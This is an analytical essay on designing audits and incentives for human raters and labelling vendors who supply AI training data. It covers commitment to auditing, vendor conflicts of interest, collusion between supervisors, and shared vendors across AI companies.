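A deposit that raters forfeit if their appeal fails would discourage weak appeals. With a $10 deposit, an appeal would earn a careful rater $5 on average and cost a rater who labels at random $2.50. But an EU platform probably could not charge for a review that its workers have a legal right to request.

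Few raters would go to court over $20, so raters have an incentive to combine their claims. Companies may prefer to keep disputes private and separate. Mercor has asked a federal judge in Texas to send a proposed class action over worker status to arbitration (Morse, 2026, *AI Startup Says Worker Must Arbitrate Misclassification Suit*).

### The temptation to stop auditing

Even if the stake is large enough and nobody disputes the results, the company is tempted to skip the audits once the labels have arrived. But if raters expect it to skip them, they will guess, and audits become worthwhile again.

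*Efficient Committed Budget for Implementing Target Audit Probability for Many Inspectees* (Yim, 2009) describes the standard version of this problem, in which a tax collector can't commit to its audits. In equilibrium, taxpayers cheat some of the time and the collector audits some of the time, and neither side can gain by changing only its own behavior.

Suppose careful labelling costs a rater $5 more per batch than guessing, and an audit costs the company $3. Each audit catches a guesser half the time, and a rater who is caught forfeits $100 of pay to the company. Raters are indifferent between care and guessing when the company audits one label in 10% of batches, because guessing then loses them 10% × 50% × $100 = $5 on average. The company is indifferent between auditing and skipping when raters guess on 6% of batches, because an audit then recovers 6% × 50% × $100 = $3 on average.

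If a company could commit to auditing slightly more than 10% of batches, raters would stop guessing. Without that commitment, it still audits 10% of batches, but raters guess on 6% of batches.

A legal cap on the stake therefore increases both auditing and guessing. If the rater can lose only $20, the company has to audit 50% of batches, and raters guess on 30%, because catching a guesser now brings in too little to pay for frequent audits. The share of guessed batches would be lower if finding a bad batch had other benefits, such as letting the company replace it before training.

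Khalil's *Auditing Without Commitment* (1997) models a principal that can also redesign the contract and an agent whose production cost is private. The principal audits more often when it can't commit to auditing than when it can. It must also trade off efficient production against compliance, and it asks high-cost agents to produce more than it would if it knew their costs.

The temptation to skip audits is stronger if raters earn bonuses only on audited labels. In the example with 80 audits and a $20 bonus, skipping all of them saves $240 in checking costs and about $1,200 in bonuses that a careful rater would have earned.

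Raters would soon notice if 80 weekly audits stopped, but the absence of rare audits is harder to notice. If the company promises to audit one label in 2,500, a rater who produces 1,000 labels a week has about a 5% chance of going seven and a half weeks without an audit, even if the company keeps its promise. Pollrich (2017) notes in *Mediated audits* that random audit policies are extremely difficult to enforce for this reason, and that outsiders may be unable to tell whether the principal put any effort into an audit.

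### Making the threat believable

One solution is to pay for the audits in advance. If the company has already paid the checkers for the month, it saves nothing by skipping audits, although it may be tempted to give the checkers other work.

The company's sampling method affects how large this budget must be. Yim compares several methods and warns that an excessive budget ties up money that has better uses. If the company audits each of 1,000 batches independently with probability 10%, it will run 100 audits on average but must be ready for about 130. If it draws exactly 100 batches at random, each batch has the same 10% chance of an audit, and the company needs a budget for only 100. As the number of batches grows, it would have to increase the budget to keep the audit rate from falling.

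Another solution is to let somebody else decide how many audits to run. Mookherjee (1989), in *Delegation as Commitment*, shows that a government can hand its tax-audit policy to a manager, with a simple incentive scheme based on publicly observable totals, and do as well as if it had full commitment. It can't do as well if it keeps control and commits itself to the same totals. A labelling company might pay an audit manager for completing a published number of audits, so the manager has no reason to stop when the audits find nothing.

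In Pollrich's model, a mediator solves the problem by limiting what the principal learns. The agent reports privately to the mediator, who then picks a contract at random from a set that depends on the report. The principal sees the contract but not the report, and so remains uncertain enough to find an audit worthwhile. This is less useful for labelling, because the company can already learn almost nothing about a rater's effort from a label.

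After raters submit their labels, the company could also use a public lottery to choose which ones to audit. Anyone could then check which labels were due for an audit and ask for the results. But a lottery can't prove that the checker read the answers, and checkers can be careless too.

An outside auditor doesn't help either if they can make deals with the people they check. Khalil and Lawarree (2006), in *Incentives for Corruptible Auditors in the Absence of Commitment*, find that an auditor whose independence is easy to compromise can be useless, and that even very stiff penalties for fraud don't make such audits worthwhile. Their case for independent external auditors applies to labelling when the firm that recruits the raters also employs the auditor.

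The commitment problem is mildest when audits are useful to the company apart from deterring careless work. Each audit produces a second label from a trusted judge, which can go into the training data or reveal that the guidelines are unclear. If the second label is worth at least the $3 the audit costs, the company has a reason to keep auditing even when every rater is careful.

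## Labelling vendors as middlemen

In the contracts discussed so far, the company that wants the labels also hires the raters, audits them and sets their pay. Liu, Wang and colleagues likewise model only an AI company and a rater. In practice, a vendor often stands between the two. It employs the reviewers who check the raters' work, and it sells the finished labels to the AI company, its client. Any reward or penalty the client sets applies first to the vendor and affects the raters only if the vendor passes it on.

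### From the client to the rater

The former journalist who rated chatbot conversations for Mercor reached the vendor through another firm. 凤凰网, which calls her Katya, reports that Crossing Hurdles advertised the work and sent applicants to Mercor, where an AI program interviewed her. The job offer required a background check and monitoring software on her computer.

On Katya's first project, several hundred people wrote questions for a chatbot, ideal answers, and detailed criteria for judging other answers. Each task took hours, and other workers then reviewed it. Managers called the customer only "the client" and never told Katya whose model she was training. The project stopped two days after she started, and a supervisor announced a few days later that it was cancelled.

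Someone in Katya's position learns about the client's audits only from the vendor. A client can't deter guessing by announcing an audit rate if the raters never hear about it. Raters also have little future work to protect when projects can end within days.

Scale AI divided the work in a similar way. Landymore reports in *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into* that a team assigned contractors to projects and "queue managers" reviewed and approved their submissions. The contractors worked through Remotasks and Outlier, which Scale owned. According to TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files*, Scale also recorded individual contractors' performance in publicly accessible Google Docs spreadsheets, which listed their personal email addresses next to labels such as "high quality", "low quality" and "cheating".

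Pay varies widely between vendors. *AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs* (2026), from the job board AITraining.jobs, gives a median advertised rate of $50 an hour across 49 platforms, with most rates between $35 and $150. The same site's *The AI Training Rate Card* compares platforms that advertise the same kind of work to US residents. In the typical category, the best-paying platform offered 4.35 times as much as the worst-paying one. In law, medicine and finance, Surge AI advertised $300 an hour and Volga Partners $24.

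These are advertised rates, and raters may earn less for the time they put in. AWU-CWA and TechEquity's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report on American data workers, lists unpaid training, unpaid waiting for work, time pressure and unclear evaluation metrics among their problems. Unclear metrics weaken any performance contract, because raters who don't know what reviewers are looking for can't tell whether extra care will raise their pay.

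### Reported failures at Scale AI

The most detailed account of a vendor's quality control failing concerns the Scale AI programme for Google in which contributors submitted gibberish and AI-generated reasoning. Landymore's article summarises a 2025 investigation by *Inc.* magazine, based on internal documents and interviews with former contractors. Scale had intended to staff the programme with experts, but a former queue manager said nobody verified the degrees that clients required. The manager also recalled the assignment team sending 800 "spammers" to one group, where they filled all the tasks with junk. There were too few reviewers to track them down, and some who were caught came back by using a VPN to disguise their location.

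Scale's countermeasures were crude. In memos and guidelines, it told staff to reject or remove contributors from certain countries, including Egypt, Kenya, Pakistan and Venezuela. Removing people by country may reduce spam, but it gives raters no reason to take more care, because careful raters in those countries lose their work while careless ones elsewhere keep theirs. Supervisors were also advised to run submissions through ZeroGPT, a tool for detecting AI-written text.

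A Scale spokesperson told *Inc.* that the story was full of inaccuracies, and that the documents showed safeguards for removing spam before customers received anything. The two accounts are partly compatible, since Scale's memos about spam show that it was finding some. The dispute is over how much spam reached customers, and neither side gave a figure that an outsider could check. To find out, Google would have needed to sample the delivered work itself.

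Much of the reported spam was also written work, which is easier to recognise than a careless preference label.

### The vendor's interest in a good report

Suppose a vendor sells 100 labels for $150 and pays the rater $100, roughly the same share of revenue that Mercor passes on to its contractors. One of the vendor's reviewers then finds that the rater guessed. If the vendor still owes the first rater and pays a second one to redo the batch, it loses $50 instead of making $50, so it is $100 better off if it passes the bad batch.

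A vendor can get false approvals without telling reviewers to lie, by setting a quota that leaves no time for reading or by giving more work to reviewers who approve quickly. If the client judges quality by the error rate the vendor reports, these reviewers also make that rate look better.

The conflict changes if the vendor can refuse to pay raters who fail a review. The vendor then loses only time by replacing the batch. But it would earn more by failing the rater, keeping the $100 and selling the labels anyway, so it has reason to be strict with its raters and lenient in its reports to the client. The client could insist on receiving the review results that the vendor uses to set raters' pay, so that every label the vendor refuses to pay for also counts as an error in the delivery.

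A vendor that hopes for repeat business has a reason to be honest, especially when the contract is large. But a client can only drop a vendor for poor quality if it can measure quality, so the problem of who measures it remains.

### Supervisors who collude

Economists have studied this problem since 1986, when Jean Tirole added a supervisor to the usual pair of principal and agent and allowed the supervisor to take bribes. Suzuki's *A Three-Tier Agency Model with Collusive Auditing* (2011) sets out a simple version. An able manager can gain U by pretending to be less able and doing less work for the same pay. With probability p, a supervisor obtains proof of the manager's ability, which the supervisor can hide but can't forge.

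The manager would pay up to U to keep the proof hidden. Secret payments are awkward to arrange, so each dollar the manager spends is worth only k dollars to the supervisor, where k is at most 1. To get the proof, the principal must offer the supervisor a reward of at least kU. The manager's advantage and the supervisor's reward then cost the principal an average of

(1 − p)U + pkU.

With U = $100, p = 0.6 and k = 0.5, this comes to $70, compared with $100 without a supervisor. With k = 1 it is still $100, so the supervisor saves the principal nothing.

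For a vendor's reviewers, k is probably close to 1. The vendor already pays their wages and decides how much work they get, so it can reward silence without any secret transfer. A client would therefore gain little by offering the vendor's own reviewers a bonus for honesty.

*Collusion in Hierarchical Agency* (Kofman and Lawarree, 1993) compares internal auditors, who cost nothing but may collude, with external auditors, who cost money but never collude. It shows that the best contract may send in external auditors at random. The model also contradicts Becker's argument for the heaviest possible penalties. A manager who faces a harsher punishment will pay a bigger bribe to avoid it, which makes collusion more expensive to prevent, so maximum deterrence isn't desirable even when audits are free.

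A vendor may also be tempted to hide bad work. Suppose it must refund $150 when it reports a bad batch, and loses $600 if an outside audit finds that it hid one. Hiding pays unless the client audits at least 25% of the batches that the vendor passes. If the client doubles the refund to $300 to make the vendor more careful, it has to audit 50%. A client that relies on a vendor's reports should therefore keep the refund fairly low and set a much higher penalty for hiding a bad batch.

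At g = 0.5, recognising a batch labelled by coin flip takes about 38 checks, which cost $114 at $3 each. Auditing a quarter of the batches therefore adds an average of $28.50 to the cost of each $150 batch.

*Optimal Auditing in Hierarchical Relationships* (Kessler, 2004) finds that the frequency of audits makes no difference if a colluding auditor can only conceal evidence, but matters, along with accuracy, if the auditor can falsify it. Preference labelling seems to fit the second case, because a reviewer can claim to prefer either answer and nobody can prove otherwise.

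Reviewers can also collude by not checking the work. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) studies an agent who pays the supervisor not to monitor, and shows that the principal can ignore this possibility if monitoring is cheap and likely to reveal something. Reviewing two long answers is slow and often inconclusive, so a client probably can't ignore reviewers who approve work without reading it.

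### When the outside auditor can be bought too

The case for external auditors depends on their honesty. In later work on audits without commitment, Khalil and Lawarrée found that an easily compromised auditor can be useless. Kofman and Lawarrée (1996), in *A prisoner's dilemma model of collusion deterrence*, assume that no honest supervisor is available and have two corruptible supervisors check each other.

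Suppose an honest report would cost the vendor $150. Two reviewers examine the batch separately, and the vendor can offer them bribes of at most $150 in total, or $75 each. If their reports differ, the client rewards the reviewer who exposed the bad batch and penalizes the one who passed it. If the reward and the penalty are each slightly more than $75, each reviewer does better to be honest, whatever the other does. The reward must not exceed $150, or the vendor and a reviewer could profit by staging a discovery and splitting the money.

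This arrangement fails if the reviewers can talk to each other, and they are more likely to collude if they meet repeatedly. Two reviewers at the same vendor would probably do both, so at least one should come from outside the vendor.

Double reviews are expensive, so a principal may want to send a second reviewer only some of the time. Kofman and Lawarrée find that, with realistic limits on rewards and punishments, this works if the principal tells only some of the second reviewers that they are second and doesn't let the agent know which ones. It fails if the principal always tells reviewers whether they are first or second, or never does. A reviewer who finds a bad batch and knows they are second also knows that the first reviewer lied. They are certain to get the reward if they report it, so they will demand a bribe at least as large as the reward. The agent has already bribed the first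 reviewer and can't afford to pay that much again.

In the model, reviewers never make mistakes and can prove what they found. With preference labels at g = 0.5, two honest reviewers disagree on a quarter of the pairs, so punishing every disagreement would punish honest people. The scheme suits factual errors that a third party can verify, or verdicts on whole batches, each based on many checks.

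### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The closest field test of these ideas comes from industrial pollution. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories with high pollution potential must hire private auditors to measure their emissions three times a year and report the results to the state regulator. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment, run with the regulator, that tested a different system at 473 factories.

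Under the existing system, factories chose their auditors and paid them about 24,000 rupees on average. Proper measurements at a textile plant, the most common type of factory in the study, cost about 40,000 rupees, so many auditors were presumably not taking all the readings they reported. When independent engineers repeated the measurements, 59% of their readings for airborne particles were above the legal limit, but only 7% of the auditors' were. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' particle readings fell in a narrow band just below the limit, compared with 19% of the engineers'. Across all pollutants, 29% of audit readings falsely showed that a factory was within the limit.

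The researchers randomly chose about half of the factories for a new system with four parts:

- They assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew the percentage but not which readings the engineers would repeat.
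- In the second year, the fee depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the engineers'. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

False reports of compliance fell by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported compliance less often at the factories under the new one, so the result can't be explained by better auditors choosing to join the new system. Some misreporting continued. At the factories under the new system, 39% of the auditors' particle readings were still just below the limit, compared with 14% of the engineers' readings.

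The factories also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average. A few very dirty factories account for part of this figure, which drops to between 0.11 and 0.14 when the researchers cap the most extreme readings. The reductions came mainly from the worst polluters, for which the regulator reserved its harshest penalties. The share of readings within the limit barely changed.

Because the researchers introduced the new system as a package, the experiment can't show how much each part contributed. Auditors already reported more pollution in the first year, when the repeat measurements carried no stated penalty, although they may have expected to lose work if they did badly. Reported pollution then rose by 0.26 standard deviations when accuracy pay began. This suggests that accuracy pay helped, but the comparison is between two years, not randomly chosen groups. Duflo and colleagues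 argue that the parts depend on one another, because repeat measurements do little if a factory can still hire the most lenient auditor, and a higher fee does little if the factory can still bribe the auditor.

### What carries over to labels

In labelling, the vendor corresponds to the factory, its reviewers to the auditors, and the client to the regulator. The client could choose the reviewers itself, assign them to deliveries at random, pay them enough to cover careful reading, and have independent experts repeat a fifth of their reviews. Each step would reduce the vendor's power over the reviewers.

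Pollution is easier to check than preference, because two honest engineers with the same instruments should get similar readings. But the comparison in Gujarat works even if some pairs of readings differ, because honest errors tend to cancel out, while auditors who favour their clients err mostly in one direction.

A client can look for the same kind of bias in reviews. Suppose the vendor's reviewers disagree with 10% of the labels they check, and independent judges disagree with 25% of a similar sample. With 400 labels in each sample, the 15-point gap would be nearly six times its standard error, so chance would be very unlikely to explain it, even if nobody could tell which individual labels were wrong. The two groups might still differ in taste or instructions, so the client should give both the same guidelines before accusing anyone of leniency.

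The Gujarat regulator also had stronger powers than an AI company, whose strongest threat to a vendor is to stop buying from it. The regulator could cut off a factory's water or electricity, and about a tenth of the factories had lost their supply at least once in the year before the study.

### Auditing a whole delivery

The client can also skip the vendor's reviewers and audit the labels itself. Suppose 200 raters each produce 500 labels, and the vendor sells all 100,000 for $150,000. The client has its own experts judge a random sample of 4,000 at $3 each, which costs $12,000. If g = 0.5 and every rater is careful, the experts should agree with 75% of the labels.

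The sample measures the overall agreement rate to within about 1.4 percentage points. But it contains only about 20 labels from each rater, and the client needs 38 to tell a careful rater from one who guesses at random. It also can't show how carelessness is distributed among raters. The client would expect 72.5% agreement whether every rater guessed on a tenth of their labels or 180 raters were careful and 20 guessed on everything.

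The client can still give the vendor the right incentive. If careful labelling takes effort worth 40 cents a label, raters who guessed on the whole delivery would save $40,000 in effort and lower agreement by 25 points. A penalty of $1,600 for each point therefore makes the vendor pay for all the effort its raters save. A single rater who guesses lowers agreement by an eighth of a point, which costs the vendor $200, the value of the effort that rater saved.

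An advantage of having a middleman is that a large vendor can spread the luck of noisy audits over many people, so it can bear this penalty much more easily than a rater could. With careful raters, luck moves the vendor's payment by about $1,100 either way, less than 1% of the price. If each rater instead faced an equivalent penalty of $8 a point on 20 audits, luck would move their pay by about $77, or 15% of the $500 they earn.

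A careless rater pays none of the penalty charged to the vendor unless the vendor passes it on. Under flat pay, a rater who guesses saves $200 and loses nothing. If the vendor divides the penalty equally among all 200 raters, the one who guessed loses $1.

To pass the penalty on fairly, the vendor has to find out which raters were careless, which may cost more than the penalty. If 20 of the 200 raters flip coins, the vendor loses $4,000. Testing every rater with 38 ordinary audits would cost $22,800, so paying the penalty would be cheaper unless the same raters stayed for at least six deliveries. The client would have to charge about $9,100 a point to make the tests worthwhile on a single delivery. At that rate, a delivery made up entirely of coin flips would cost the vendor more than the delivery's full price.

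Golden questions change this calculation, because five perfectly clear comparisons are enough to tell a careful rater from a coin-flipper. Five for each rater would cost at most $3,000, so the vendor would save money by using them. But they would miss raters who copy an AI that gets clear cases right. If the AI matches the client's experts on 70% of ordinary pairs, detecting one such rater would take about 860 audits, more than the number of labels each rater produced. Twenty of these raters would lower overall agreement by only half a point and cost the vendor $800, so a vendor that wanted to make money would leave them alone.

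The client could do more of this work itself if the vendor attached a permanent code to each rater's labels. The client could then combine each rater's audits across deliveries, and after two deliveries it would have enough to spot a rater who labels at random. The contract could also require the vendor to pass bonuses on to particular raters. But the vendor assigns the codes, so it could give a new one to a rater with a bad record.

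## Several AI companies buying from one vendor

A large vendor usually sells to several competing AI companies. Each client signs its own contract and decides how much to audit, but the vendor recruits, trains and reviews the raters for all of them. One client's audits can therefore affect the labels the others receive.

### Which companies share a vendor

Scale AI used to supply Google, Meta and OpenAI at the same time, according to *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup’s Meta deal* (Metz, 2025). In June 2025, Meta invested $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang. Meta's shares carry no votes, but Wang stayed on Scale's board, according to *How Meta’s $14.3B Scale AI investment triggers shake-up* (Nguyen, 2025). Other clients worried that Meta would learn about their work. Scale's top lawyer tried to reassure them in a blog post, and its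 executives said it would not share other customers' confidential information with Meta (*OpenAI drops Scale AI as a data provider following Meta deal*).

Google, Scale's largest customer, reportedly planned to leave anyway. It accounted for about $150 million of Scale's $870 million revenue in 2024 and had planned to spend about $200 million in 2025, according to Reuters figures in Net Influencer's *Google To Cut Ties With Scale AI Following Meta Investment*. Verdict reported that Microsoft and xAI were also considering leaving. Meta's investment explains only part of the lost business, because OpenAI began phasing out its work with Scale before the deal, according to a spokesperson who told Metz that it needed more specialised expertise.

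The departing clients could turn to other shared vendors. Surge AI's clients include Google and OpenAI (Vinn and Hu, 2025, *Scale AI's bigger rival Surge AI seeks up to $1 billion*). OpenAI came to rely more on Mercor, which also works for Anthropic and Google DeepMind (茄子, July 2026). AI companies seem willing to share a vendor with rivals as long as no rival owns a large part of it.

By late 2026, the argument had shifted to Chinese clients. King (2026), in *Top US data companies supplying data to Chinese AI*, names Surge, Mercor, AfterQuery and Turing as vendors that reportedly serve both Chinese and American labs. The founders of two rivals, Micro1 and Scale AI, have criticised Mercor over these sales. Mercor's chief executive replied that Chinese clients bring in less than 1% of revenue and denied helping anyone copy OpenAI's or Anthropic's models, according to Куликова in *Миллиардеры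 ИИ-рынка поссорились из-за Mercor*.

It is less clear who Scale's current customers are. Its blog was promoting work for governments in November 2026, but that doesn't show which leading AI labs still buy from it.

A vendor can also have several clients inside one AI company. The Information reports that at some labs, individual teams or researchers often sign their own contracts with vendors, while OpenAI has a central data team. *Foreign influence risks in the AI data annotation sector* (Hovde, 2025) puts each leading lab's spending on annotation at roughly $1 billion a year, which is enough to justify some coordination.

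### Two principals and one agent

The theory of costly audits usually assumes a single principal. Khalil, Martimort and Parigi (2007), in *Monitoring a Common Agent*, add a second. Each principal puts up half the money for a project. The agent who runs it has no money of their own, and only the agent sees the income, θ. Each principal can ask the agent for a payment and can also spend effort on monitoring. If the two efforts are p₁ and p₂, each between 0 and 1, the principals verify a share of the income equal to

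q = p₁ + p₂ − p₁p₂.

They recover this share and split it equally, whoever did the monitoring.

For example, if p₁ = p₂ = 0.3, they verify 0.3 + 0.3 − 0.09 = 51% of the income. The 0.09 is the share that both principals verify. With an income of 100, one principal working alone would recover 30, or 15 for each of them. If the other makes the same effort, the total rises by 21, to 51. The second principal pays the full cost of its effort but receives only 10.5 of the extra income, and the first receives the other 10.5 without any extra effort.

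The agent chooses from a menu in which closer monitoring comes with a lower payment. Low-income agents choose more monitoring because they have less to lose from it.

**Principals who act as one.** If the principals agree on everything, they increase monitoring until the cost of a little more equals

(1 − F(θ)) / f(θ),

where F(θ) is the chance that income is below θ, and f(θ) measures how common incomes close to θ are. The principals pay for extra monitoring only when income is θ, but it lets them collect more from every agent with a higher income, who now gains less by pretending to have θ. Monitoring falls as income rises and reaches zero at the highest income.

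**Separate contracts, shared monitoring.** If the principals split the cost of a common monitor but each sets its own payment, they increase monitoring until its marginal cost is twice the expression above.

A principal has to accept a lower payment to persuade the agent to choose more monitoring. But more monitoring also lowers the other principal's payment, so the other principal in effect funds half of the concession. This saving exactly offsets the half of the recovered income that goes to the other principal. The first principal therefore gains as much from extra monitoring as if the two had acted as one, but pays only half the cost. Both principals reason this way and ignore the payment the other loses, so they monitor too much. The agent and both principals end up worse off than if the principals had acted as one.

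**Separate monitoring.** If neither principal can see the other's monitoring effort, each can base its contract only on its own. An agent who accepts more monitoring from one principal still accepts more from the other, but the increase is smaller. The other principal's concession is therefore smaller too, and no longer offsets the half of the recovered income that it takes. This loss is largest when income is high. Above some income level, neither principal monitors, and both take a fixed payment, as in a debt contract.

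The outcome also depends on what the principals expect of each other. If each expects the other to monitor little, each monitors little. There is a range of equilibria, and Khalil and colleagues show that in some of them the principals monitor less than they would if they acted as one.

The table applies their formulas to an example. Incomes run from 20 to 120, the probability that income exceeds θ is ((120 − θ)/100)², and effort p costs a principal 50p². With separate monitoring, the formulas give only a range.

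| Income | Share verified, acting as one | Share verified, shared monitoring | Share verified, separate monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 56% | 75% | 49% to 75% |
| 40 | 49% | 69% | 31% to 69% |
| 80 | 31% | 49% | 0% to 49% |
| 120 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Monitoring in this model only moves money from the agent to the principals, so the three of them are better off in total with less of it. Labelling is different because a careless label is worth less to the client than a careful one. If clients leave the auditing to one another, the labels get worse.

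### Separate labels, shared raters

The two principals in the model share one income, but each AI company buys its own labels. If OpenAI audits a delivery and gets a refund, Google receives none of it.

The clients share the vendor's raters, training and review system. Foody (2026), Mercor's co-founder and chief executive, writes in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* that AI labs and other businesses "draw on the same expert network, evaluation methods, and post-training infrastructure". One client's audit can therefore help another only if the vendor responds by changing something they both use, for example by removing a careless rater or improving its reviews.

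Suppose a careless rater works for two clients, and each client's audits have a 30% chance of exposing that rater. If the vendor removes exposed raters from all its projects, the chance of removal is 51%, by the same formula as before. If the vendor removes them only from the project where they failed, the chance of removal from each client's project is 30%.

Deterrence depends on whether raters can tell which client a label is for. In an earlier example, a rater who labelled 1,000 pairs a week could save $400 by guessing, but would lose $1,000 if removed. Suppose half of those labels now go to a client that audits one label a week, and half to a client that never audits. If the rater can't tell which labels are which, guessing on everything would save $400 but lose $500 on average, so they have to take care with every label. If they can tell, they will take care only with the auditing client's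 labels, and save $200 by guessing on the rest at no risk.

Mercor's managers did not tell Katya, the former journalist, which company she was working for. With this secrecy, one client's audits could also affect how raters work for other clients, but raters may still recognise a project from its guidelines or software.

Confidentiality can also stop one client's audits from benefiting the others. A client's failed labels reveal which prompts it is working on and what it considers a good answer. Companies that worried about what Meta could see at Scale are unlikely to let a vendor use this material to train raters for a competitor. A vendor could still act on just the fact that a rater failed, since that reveals very little, but only if its contract with the client allows this.

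### Where a vendor sends its best raters

One client's audits could make another client's labels worse. A vendor that pays penalties to a strict client has a reason to give that client its best raters and send the others to clients that rarely check. This is an inference from the vendor's incentives, not a documented practice.

In an earlier example, 20 of a vendor's 200 raters chose labels by flipping coins, and expert auditors agreed with 72.5% of all the labels. Suppose two clients each buy half of those labels. If the vendor divides the raters evenly, both clients get 72.5% agreement. One client audits its labels and charges the vendor $800 for each percentage point of agreement below 75%, the level careful raters reach. The other client doesn't audit. By moving all 20 coin-flippers to the second client, the vendor avoids a $2,000 penalty without reducing the total number of careless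 labels. Agreement rises to 75% for the client that audits and falls to 70% for the other.

This would reverse the prediction about free riding. Clients would have to match one another's audits, rather than rely on them, to avoid getting the worst raters. They might then audit more in total than they would if they acted together, and part of that spending would only affect which client receives the bad labels. If both clients charged the same penalty, the vendor would gain nothing by moving raters between them and could save money only by reducing carelessness.

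This kind of sorting has limits. A vendor can't move a good lawyer to a medical project, and it may not know which of its raters are careless. Clients can also detect poor data without auditing individual labels. 虎嗅网 reports that model developers now run ablations, which compare models trained with and without a particular dataset, and blacklist vendors whose data is very poor. An ablation may reveal a very bad delivery, but the experiments with random labels suggest it would easily miss one in which a fifth of the labels were random.

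The risk may grow as vendors take on smaller customers. Mercor expects foundation-model companies' share of its revenue to fall from about 91% to less than a third by 2030, according to 茄子. A bank that buys a few thousand labels is less likely than an AI lab to have its own auditors.

### Pooling audits

Clients could share their audit results instead. At g = 0.5, it takes 38 audits to tell whether a rater is flipping coins, so five clients checking the same rater separately would spend $570 in total. If they pooled their results, each would need only about eight audits, at a cost of $24.

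A shared record would also make removal a stronger threat. In the earlier example, a rater with three weeks left on a project would lose only $300 if removed, too little to deter guessing. If the rater also lost work for other clients because of a bad record, raising the loss to $900, one perfect audit a week would be enough to deter guessing.

The same feature makes mistakes more harmful. If five clients each run a test that wrongly fails 5% of careful raters, and one failure bars a rater from all five, about 23% of careful raters will lose their work. Combining the audit results into one test keeps the share of careful raters who wrongly fail at 5%, so clients should share the results of each audit and not just their verdicts on raters.

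Even then, the results may not be comparable. One client may want blunt answers and another tactful ones, so a careful rater who suits the first could do badly with the second. A pool would work best for clear comparisons that all the clients agree on, but a rater who copies an AI will probably get those right.

Clients would also be tempted to use the pool without contributing to it. To prevent this, the organiser could give each client access in proportion to the audits it supplies. The organiser would need to check some of those audits itself, because a client could submit careless ones, or give its best raters poor marks so that competitors don't hire them.

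Privacy law is another constraint. In the European Union, a record that can be traced to a particular rater is personal data even if it carries a code instead of a name. The rater can ask to see it and have errors corrected. These requests are harder to meet when the record combines the opinions of auditors at several companies, none of which wants to reveal its prompts.

Competition law limits how far the clients can coordinate. AI companies compete for raters as well as customers, so an agreement on raters' pay or on whom to exclude could look like wage-fixing or a boycott. An independent body that reported only audit results and left each client to set its own terms would carry less legal risk. But in Khalil and colleagues' model, combining shared monitoring with separate contracts leads to too much monitoring. They point out that in a syndicated loan, where several banks lend to one borrower,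 a lead manager prevents side deals between the borrower and individual lenders. Rival AI companies could not easily give anyone that much control over their contracts.

Most of these obstacles disappear when the clients are teams within the same company. If the teams have separate contracts with one vendor, the company can combine their audits, require the vendor to use the same rater codes on every project, and set one penalty for all the projects. The company would then act as a single principal, at least towards its share of the vendor's raters.
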